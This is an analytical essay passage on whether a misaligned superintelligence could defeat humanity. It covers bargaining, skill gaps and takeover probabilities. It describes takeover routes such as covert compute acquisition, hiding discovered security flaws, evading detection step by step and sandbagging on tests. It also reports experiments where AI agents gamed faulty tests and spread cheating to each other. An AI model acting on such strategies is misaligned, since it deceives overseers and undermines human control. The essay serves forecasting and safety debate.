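Even if the aims did conflict, the two sides might not fight. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model from international relations, in which war destroys some of what the sides are fighting over. Suppose the resources at stake are worth 100, the AI would win a war with probability 70%, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 to the AI and 20 to humanity. Any deal that gives the AI between 60 and 80, and humanity the rest, is better for both than war, so the game isn't zero-sum.

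The deal can fail if the sides disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance at 80% and humans put theirs at 50%, the AI expects 70 from a war and humanity expects 40. No division of 100 can give them both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and no war like this has happened before. This makes the comparison with chess awkward, because if everyone could see which side would win, the two sides would have less reason to fight.

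They might still fight if their relative strength were changing. Suppose the AI would have a 30% chance of winning this year and a 90% chance next year, with the same costs. Humanity could expect 60 from a war now. If it waited, the AI would accept no less than 80, leaving humanity with at most 20. The AI could promise to ask for less, but humanity would have no way to hold it to that promise once it was stronger.

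Goldstein's model is about AIs with roughly human-level power. He says it doesn't apply when one side is vastly stronger, as when a person steps on an anthill. Such a gap would leave little to bargain over. If the total at stake is 100, an AI that would win 99.9% of the time and lose 0.1 by fighting would demand at least 99.8, so humanity could bargain for at most 0.2% of the total.

A second reason for peace is trade. *AI rights for human safety* argues that even an AI that is better than humans at every task could gain from trading with them. Its example is an AI that wants to find prime numbers and has a limited supply of computer chips. Any chip it uses to run a robot is unavailable for finding primes. Suppose that in an hour, one chip could either find 1,000 primes or do the work of ten people. The AI would do better to hire ten people and use the chip to find primes, as long as paying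 them means giving up fewer than 1,000 primes.

The example leaves out the resources needed to keep those people alive. The food ten people eat supplies about 1,000 watts, as much power as two or three of these chips draw. An AI that could take the farmland and use it to generate electricity with few resources might find far more primes that way. Trade protects people only if they can defend what they own or if taking it would require a lot of resources. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans would have no such leverage, and compare us to the dodo, whose property rights people did not respect.

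Much stronger species have also left some animals alone. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* describes Ethiopian wolves that walk among gelada monkeys without eating the young monkeys, apparently because the geladas help them find rodents. Humans could eradicate bees but have little reason to. We can't work out how likely humanity is to survive from examples like these, or from extinctions like the dodo's, but these examples do help with Barnett's question about what winning means.

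An AI could end up with nearly all the resources in the solar system and still leave people alive on Earth, much as bees have survived alongside humans without any say in what humans do. The AI would have won if winning means controlling the most resources, and probably also by Paul Christiano's definition of a takeover, since people would be powerless to stop it. But Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast that everyone dies would be wrong. These outcomes need separate probabilities, and extinction can't be more likely than humans losing control, since it is one way for that to happen.

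### Would there be two sides?

The journalist Timothy Lee writes in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* that a person who runs their own copy of a chess program and plays the moves it recommends has about an even chance against that program. He thinks people could do the same against a dangerous AI, so the outcome would depend on whether the best AI was dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI".

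In chess, if the second-best program is rated 100 points below the best, a person who follows its advice should score about 36% against the best. If it is rated 400 points below, they should score about 9%. The best human player would probably score less than 1% without help. So an adviser makes a large difference if it is nearly as strong as the opponent and its advice is meant to help you win.

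The gap in ability between the best AI and the second-best depends on how fast AI improves as well as how long a lead the best one has. Suppose a rival is eight weeks behind. If AI's abilities, by some measure, double every 24 weeks, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.26. If they double every week, it is ahead by a factor of 256. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) expects the slower kind of growth, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and hardware takes time to build. Millidge also expects weaker AIs to form coalitions against any AI that gets too far ahead, as countries have often done. But having many competing AIs wouldn't necessarily be good for humans, since competition could favour AIs that care about little except competing.

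Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict how many powerful AIs there will be. They expect humans to lose whether there is one or several, because several AIs could make agreements that exclude us. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, or jointly build a new AI that they all trust. Humans couldn't join in, because we couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat us. They ask the reader to imagine a city whose laws put mice in charge. The mice wouldn't stay in power, though nobody could predict when the human residents would take over or what government they would set up.

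The mouse city shows how the number of sides could be unimportant if the skill gap were large enough, but not that the gap would be that large or that AIs could inspect each other. Companies keep the inner workings of their best models secret from competitors, while each company can study its own model freely. At least at first, an AI's developers would be best placed to look inside its mind. Kraus adds that AI systems might stay out of a widespread conspiracy even if they weren't perfectly aligned with human interests.

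AIs could also fail together without conspiring. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Vaid told the agents not to cheat and to report the problem if they couldn't finish the task. Among agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of those working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted.

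Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30% did three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% cheated in that later round. Warnings worked much less well if the system had already accepted the cheat. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record showed this, compared with 20% when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted.

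This matters for Lee's proposal because a million copies of one adviser aren't a million independent advisers. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their effective number is small, as it is for the rounds in a Counter-Strike match. *When AI agents clash*, a report on research at Anthropic, notes the same danger, that similar models reason in similar ways and a bad decision can spread through a network. In that research, agents matched each other's prices "to the penny" after the experimenters removed their private channel. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes real cases of bad behaviour spreading among agents, though it isn't yet clear how strong the effect was.

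None of this is evidence that AIs would unite against people. Vaid's agents copied a way of passing a test but had no common plan. About 80% of them were running the same model, every task was a programming problem, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The cheating also didn't always last. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

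Models from different companies behaved differently too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, as Lee's second-best AI would have to do. But we shouldn't rely on any one company for this, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The experiments give much more support to the worry that copies of one model will fail together than to the idea that all AIs will form a team.

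### How large is the gap?

AI is already far ahead of people at some things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and using security flaws. The model had also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

Persuasion is closer to the kind of skill an AI would need in a conflict with people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and humans tried to change people's minds about British political issues in written conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinion by about 8 percentage points and AI by about 13. None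 of 275 individual human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI's average. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

The AI normally wrote replies of about 300 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and times, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. So the AI's lead in this contest came from how much and how quickly it could write. A future AI would have the same advantage wherever it could write freely, but might lose it where people limit how fast it can communicate.

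AI does worse at tasks without a clear right answer. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that on every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 got about 82% of the marks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they were nearly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

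Those failings may not last long. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a best score of 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the leading score rose by 17 points in a month. The paper also explains that benchmarks can make AI look more capable than it is at real jobs, because they favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan similarly wrote in November 2026 of a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

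Even on benchmarks, the skill gap between two AI systems depends on the task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI shows that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A forecaster would therefore need to know which skills a contest between the two tested before predicting the winner.

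Yudkowsky and Soares are making a forecast about future systems that would surpass every human at almost every mental task, not about any of these models. That skill gap is one of their assumptions, so today's AI doesn't refute them by doing poor research or prove them right by doing brilliant mathematics.

The claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity can be circular. If "superintelligence" means an AI that could defeat humanity, the claim is true by definition, and the only uncertainty is whether anyone will build one. If it means an AI that is better than people at mental tasks, we still need an argument that being better at those tasks would let it win. Kraus stresses that intelligence isn't the same as power. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate, and less from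 clever scheming.

### Measuring a gap before the contest

*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives two ideas that could help measure a skill gap. One is the size of the handicap needed to make a game even. The better Magnus Carlsen is than his opponent, the more pieces he must give up. The other is what they call relative efficiency. Carlsen is efficient relative to you if you can't spot his mistakes, even though he makes some.

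By the second measure, Epoch's models weren't efficient relative to Epoch's staff, who could see what was wrong with the models' work. Stockfish is efficient relative to almost everybody in ordinary chess games. But a long run of wins may not show efficiency. KataGo looked efficient relative to human Go players until researchers found the ring attack.

The persuasion study came close to measuring a handicap by showing roughly how much speed the AI had to give up before it lost its lead over coached debaters. A company could run a similar test for a takeover by asking an AI to steal a secret from a copy of the company's network while a human team tried to stop it. Researchers could strengthen the team with more people, better monitoring or help from other AIs until each side won half the time.

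Such exercises couldn't include the whole economy or the years of planning involved in a real contest, and an AI might hold back if it recognised the test. They would still be better evidence about the relevant skill gap than a mathematics score, and repeating them with each new model would show how quickly the necessary handicap was growing.

### Rules nobody knows, and unequal starting positions

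Timothy Lee also objects that the world favours the smarter side much less than chess does. Chess players can see every piece and know all the rules, so a program can work out the consequences of a move many moves ahead. Generals don't know where all the enemy's forces are, and scientists don't know what an experiment will show. Lee thinks some systems, such as living things and elections, may be too complex for any intelligence to predict or control fully. Progress would then depend on trial and error, which takes time.

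If a project takes 100 days, with 20 spent thinking and 80 spent waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster would still need slightly more than 80 days. To finish much sooner, it would have to learn more from each experiment or find a quicker way to run them. Kraus says that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do both, by running simulations, getting more out of existing data and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could save a very large amount of time, but doubts that it would make inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories easy.

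The reply to Lee is that humans don't know the rules either. A commenter on the forum post *When do brains beat brawn in chess* compares humanity to a four-year-old who is playing their third game of chess and keeps forgetting half the rules. If nobody knows the rules at the start, the side that learns them faster has an advantage it wouldn't have in a game everyone has already mastered. An AI also doesn't need to predict a system completely to influence it, just as a pinball player doesn't need to know where the ball will be after 12 bounces.

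This reply is good but limited, because it assumes that nobody would stop the AI from learning. Learning the rules of a conflict with humanity would require trying things that people might notice. Humans can also change some of the rules, for example by passing laws or improving security at AI companies and biology laboratories. Kraus thinks the book's story of an AI takeover sometimes assumes that the rest of the world would not change while AI advanced.

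Lee's other contrast is about resources. Chess players begin with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would begin with almost nothing, while governments and companies would control the armies, factories and money. Lee points out that the scientists who helped the Allies win the Second World War, such as Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing, needed governments to use their ideas, and none of them gained much political power. But as far as we know, none of them was trying to take over. The example shows that brilliant people don't automatically become powerful, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if they tried.

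Yudkowsky and Soares again reply with the example of a handicap. Carlsen could play most people without one of his rooks and still win. At a crude 200 rating points per pawn, and five pawns per rook, the handicap would lower his effective rating from a peak of 2882 to about 1900, still well above a casual player's. Chess players know roughly how much skill makes up for a missing rook because many of them have played without one. We have no comparable estimate of how much intelligence would make up for lacking control of, say, the electricity supply.

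The starting position could also change. A chess player can't increase their number of pieces, but an AI can copy itself. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that even AIs no smarter than people would be dangerous if they rivaled humanity in numbers and resources. Ten thousand copies, doubling every three months, would pass ten billion in five years. But they would need computers, which people own. Humanity would keep its material advantage only as long as people noticed the growth and were willing to stop it. They might welcome the growth if the AIs were doing useful work.

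### Which conditions hold

| Condition | Status | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposed aims | Disputed | Which aims training produces, and whether they are open-ended |
| An agreed meaning of "winning" | Not met, but forecasters could fix this | Whether they mean more resources, control or extinction |
| Two sides | Disputed | Whether the best AIs stay close together, and whether any of them help people |
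| A known skill gap | Assumed for future systems, uneven in present ones | Tests of the abilities a takeover would need |
| Known and fixed rules | Not met | How fast each side learns, and what people change meanwhile |
| Starting resources | In humanity's favour today | Whether AIs can gain resources before people stop them |

The skill gap affects most of the other conditions. If it were as large as the gap between people and mice, a second AI that didn't care about us would be no help, our resources would be hard to defend, and we would have little to bargain with. To predict that we would lose, we would still have to know that the AI's aims conflicted with ours. If the gap were closer to the one between a world champion and a strong grandmaster, then allies, resources and the chance of a deal could each change who was likely to win.

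## AI against humanity: would the stronger side's win be predictable?

Suppose a superintelligence wanted something incompatible with human control and was the stronger side. Its win might still not be easy to predict, since stronger sides sometimes lose. We count the AI as winning if people permanently lose control of what happens on Earth, whether or not they survive.

### Many routes to victory

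Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have many separate ways to win and would need only one to work. Suppose it had ten, each with an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the AI would win about 89% of the time. With 30 ways to win, it would win 99.9% of the time.

But the routes may share a step. Whichever route it took, the AI might need to get hold of a lot of computing power without anyone noticing. If that step has probability s, and each route then works with probability q, the chance of winning is

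s × (1 − (1 − q)¹⁰)

which can never exceed s. In every row of the table, each of the ten routes has a 20% chance of working when we consider it alone.

| Chance of the shared step | Chance that each route then works | Chance that at least one route works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% | 89% |
| 80% | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |

An objection to a step that all the routes share therefore counts against every takeover scenario, not just one. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that there may also be many ways to complete that step. For example, an AI that needed computing power might steal it, rent it under a false name or earn the money to buy it.

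A forecaster's uncertainty can have the same effect as a shared step. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence would be capable enough for each route to have a 40% chance of working, and a 50% chance that it would be too weak for any of them. We would then give each route a 20% chance, but the AI's overall chance would stay at about 50%, however many routes we added.

### Trying again

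An AI that failed once might be able to try again. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding, a 20% chance that people catch the AI and shut it down for good, and a 60% chance of changing nothing. If P is the chance that the AI eventually succeeds, then

P = 0.2 + 0.6P

because an attempt that changes nothing leaves the AI where it started. This gives P = 50%. If people caught the AI on only 5% of attempts, its chance would rise to 80%.

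People might also learn from failed attempts. Suppose nobody catches the AI, but each failure leads to better security that halves the AI's chance of success on the next attempt, from 20% to 10%, then 5%, and so on. The chance that it ever succeeds is then only about 35%, however long it keeps trying.

If an AI learned faster than its opponents, its chances would rise instead. It could also wait to try anything until its chances were much better than 20%, so years without an incident would be weak evidence of safety. Even if people stopped one AI, the next might succeed. If five AI systems tried in turn, each with a 50% chance, and people learned nothing from the earlier attempts, at least one would succeed 97% of the time.

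### Openings that nobody knew about

We can only list the routes that somebody has thought of. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI described an opening that almost any list would have missed. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws are mathematical, so they have been there from the start. They don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies say they aren't an immediate threat to the public.

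Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies won't publish their methods, so outsiders can't yet judge how much an attacker could do with them. But the companies' announcement is good evidence that important systems have flaws no human has noticed, even in a field where experts test each other's work by trying to break it. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described smaller findings: an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

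In all these cases, defenders found the weaknesses and had time to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about them, and they plan to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now. This supports Timothy Lee's view that people can use AI to defend themselves against AI.

However, finding a weakness doesn't remove it. If an attacker had a 5% chance each month of discovering the same weakness, the chance of discovering it within seven months, about the time the two companies have given themselves, would be 30%. For an organisation that takes three years to switch, it would be 84%. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies warned that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI.

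The defenders also learned of these weaknesses because they could see the models' work. An AI that wanted control would have a reason to hide such a discovery. The findings therefore make it more likely that a superintelligence could exploit weaknesses we don't know about, but they are weaker evidence about whether we would find those weaknesses first. Exploiting a weakness also might not be enough to win, since an AI that could read secret messages would still have to use what it learned to gain control of something.

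### One gamble or thousands of exchanges

If an AI's takeover depended on one surprise move with a 70% chance of success, it would fail 30% of the time. A long struggle over computer networks, money and public opinion might instead involve thousands of small exchanges. If these were independent, a side with a slightly better than even chance of winning each one would almost always win most of them.

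Predicting that the stronger side will win assumes that it can lose some exchanges and still win. If its plan depends on secrecy, one discovery may end it. An AI with a 98% chance of going unnoticed at each step has only a 36% chance of getting through 50 steps. For a 95% chance overall, it needs about a 99.9% chance at each step. Each added step makes such a plan less likely to succeed, just as each extra round makes the best team less likely to win a knockout tournament.

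People would have the same problem if a single successful attack could defeat them. A defence that stops 99% of attacks has less than a 1% chance of stopping 500 in a row. To predict who would win, we need to know which side could recover from its mistakes.

The exchanges would probably also be correlated. Copies of one AI share its flaws, and much of the world relies on the same software and cryptography. A war or a long power cut could affect thousands of exchanges at once. Correlated exchanges count as fewer independent ones, so a side with a small advantage might gain little from a longer contest, as in Counter-Strike.

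Correlation between exchanges matters much less if the AI's advantage is large. Suppose the AI won 90% of exchanges on average, and the exchanges were as correlated as rounds of Counter-Strike. Shared conditions would make the AI the weaker side in fewer than 1% of contests. For an AI as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, correlation would hardly change the forecast.

### Clever plans in an unpredictable world

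A large advantage in intelligence might give only a small advantage in the contest. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that intelligence brings diminishing returns when people plan far ahead. Errors in a forecast grow with time until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra intelligence helps most with questions that are neither easy nor hopeless, and Barak and Edelman think long-term strategy is often close to hopeless because it depends on what many other people will do.

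Barak and Edelman distinguish AI with short-term goals from AI with long-term goals. Short-term AI produces things that people can judge when they are finished, such as software or a bridge design. Long-term AI follows a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until it has played out. They imagine one company with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another run entirely by AI. They expect the second company to have little or no advantage, because AI would help most with engineering and both companies have AI engineers. They think a takeover attempt would be a similar contest, between long-term AI and people aided by short-term AI.

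Barak and Edelman take some of their evidence from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of large companies 0.85, and mayors 0.6. If quick processing of information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, who score about 3 standard deviations above average.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) offers another explanation for these scores. Companies may have to choose between intelligence and other qualities, such as charisma, and an AI might not face that trade-off. The scores also come from people, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range. AI Impacts concludes that the skill gap may be smaller than we would expect, but that Barak and Edelman haven't shown it to be close to zero.

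Barak and Edelman also doubt that long-term planning is easy to train. If each step of a task has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a system will complete 100 steps only about once in 38,000 tries, so it will rarely receive a reward to learn from. But their examples of advanced AI are systems like GPT-3 and AlphaZero, so this part of their argument is several years out of date.

Lee doubts that any intelligence could fully predict wars or elections, and finds support in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They write that if evolution ran again in very similar circumstances, it wouldn't produce the peacock's tail, and that nobody, however clever, could predict what it would produce. In Understanding AI, Lee points out a tension between this claim and their guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life.

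The two claims in the book don't contradict each other. An engineer can design a bridge that stands up even if they can't predict what bridges other engineers would have designed. But Lee is right to question the estimate of a week, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call a "wild guess".

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus argues that people would be an AI's biggest problem. He applies the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of "friction", the many ways in which the world resists a plan. One example is the invasion of Ukraine, which Vladimir Putin planned with few advisers while spies and officers told him what he wanted to hear. Software can meet friction too, as when Uber and Lyft drivers worked together to trick the companies' software into raising prices. Elkus concedes that examples like these don't decisively refute takeover scenarios. Friction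 would also hinder governments trying to agree on how to stop an AI.

If wars and politics are as unpredictable as Lee and Elkus believe, we should be less confident that a superintelligence would win. But that doesn't make humanity likely to win, because someone who can't predict a war at all shouldn't be 95% sure that either side will win.

### Steering without predicting far ahead

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, agrees that no AI could make a single plan for world conquest that covered every possibility. But a limit on prediction doesn't mean that humans are close to it. In a forecasting tournament that Philip Tetlock ran, the best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Sotala adds that the size of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs may limit human intelligence. It would be a coincidence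 if these biological limits fell exactly where more intelligence stops being useful.

The tournament shows that most people could forecast better than they do, but not how much better an AI could forecast than the best participants. Sotala says the size of any such advantage is unclear.

An AI might not need to predict very far ahead. Sotala compares it to an expert game player, who can't work out a winning strategy from the first move but adapts to each new position better than a novice does. If the errors in a plan double every day, a planner who starts one unit off course and never checks will be 1,024 units off after ten days, while one who corrects the error to within one unit every day will never be more than two units off. Expert pinball players catch the ball for the same reason, to stop errors from building up.

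AI Impacts gives the example of cloud seeding, which lets people exert some control over the weather, despite its chaos, if they keep adjusting what they do. Some chaotic systems need less adjustment. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* notes that a fast enough vibration will hold it upright.

A planner can also avoid the unpredictable parts of a problem. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) questions the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited. A commenter on the forum version replies that a capable AI would make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

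Steering by feedback has limits in a contest, however. The planner must see what is happening and be strong enough to correct it while an opponent tries to push things off course. It also has to keep acting, which makes secrecy harder. An AI that made one correction a day, with a 99.9% chance of going unnoticed each time, would have about a 31% chance of being noticed within a year. People can steer by feedback too, and they would have AI to help them. Sotala mentions that people might use narrower AI systems to detect and respond to a more general one but leaves that question aside, while Barak and Edelman treat it as central.

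*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, since if chaos made successful planning impossible, humans couldn't plan successfully either. It would be very hard to show, in reply, that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, leaving an AI little to discover. That would mean ruling out every way of avoiding or controlling chaotic systems, as well as most future human progress.

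That is a good answer to anyone who thinks chaos guarantees our safety. It gives less support to someone confident that a superintelligence would win, because that person needs positive evidence that enough patterns remain for an AI to exploit. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay correctly objects that an AI needs only one clever long-term plan that works, but this doesn't show how likely such a plan is to exist.

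### Which end states would last?

If we knew where the world would settle, we might be able to forecast the long run without predicting how any contest would go. In the discussion of MIRI's strategy, someone gave Matthew Barnett the example of a chemical reaction, where the final mixture is easier to predict than the unstable molecules that form on the way. Barnett accepted the example because chemists have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect an equilibrium. But Barnett had yet to see a compelling argument that advanced AI would lead to a particular, easily predicted equilibrium that hardly depends on how people develop the technology. Even if it did, we would need more evidence to conclude that everyone would be dead.

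One answer is that some outcomes are permanent, however we reach them. Nobody can undo extinction. An AI that had taken control would also have a reason to keep it, and could make exact copies of itself, whereas human dictators grow old and die. Its control might still end if it broke down or a rival AI defeated it, but people might be no better off afterwards.

If people can lose control for good but can never secure it for good, they are more likely to have lost it as more time passes. Human control doesn't look permanent, because it lasts only until somebody builds an AI that can take it away. A similar problem arises when a chess program evaluates a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces. A player may be a queen ahead now and lose their own queen on the next move, so the program keeps searching until the captures are over. A forecaster who expects people to be in control of AI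 in 2040 should likewise ask what would happen next.

Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, doesn't think a pause in AI development would be a permanent solution, though with luck and well-designed laws it might buy "quite a few decades". Governments could limit how much computing power companies use to train AI. But he expects they would have to keep lowering the limit, because better algorithms would let developers build a dangerous AI with less computing power.

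As with other hazards, how much the chance of losing control grows over time depends on how fast the annual risk falls. At a constant 2% a year, the chance of losing control within a century would be 87%. If the risk started at 2% and fell by a tenth each year, the chance of ever losing control would be 18%.

People might also make their control permanent. Bensinger supports work on enhancing human abilities, and plausibly on aligning AI with human values, alongside a pause. Suppose that each year such work has a 3% chance of securing human control for good, while the chance of losing control that year is 2%. People would then lose control in about 40% of cases, the same odds as a flood destroying the old bridge before the council replaced it.

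Early choices could change those odds. If they cut the yearly chance of losing control to 1% and raised the yearly chance of securing it to 6%, people would lose control in only about 14% of cases. We could then be nearly certain that the world would reach one of the two end states, but much less certain which one, as with lock-in between competing technologies.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of this, because their forecast is conditional. They think everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, but they don't think someone is bound to build it. According to Bensinger, much of MIRI's work now aims to make a halt more likely, which would be pointless if the outcome were the same whatever people did.

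Barnett's objection still applies to the conditional forecast. We can't build superhuman AI many times, with different companies and different safety measures, and compare the results as Driesch did with his embryos. So Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue that careful developers would get the same result as careless ones. If more care could save us, we couldn't predict the outcome without also predicting how careful the developers will be.
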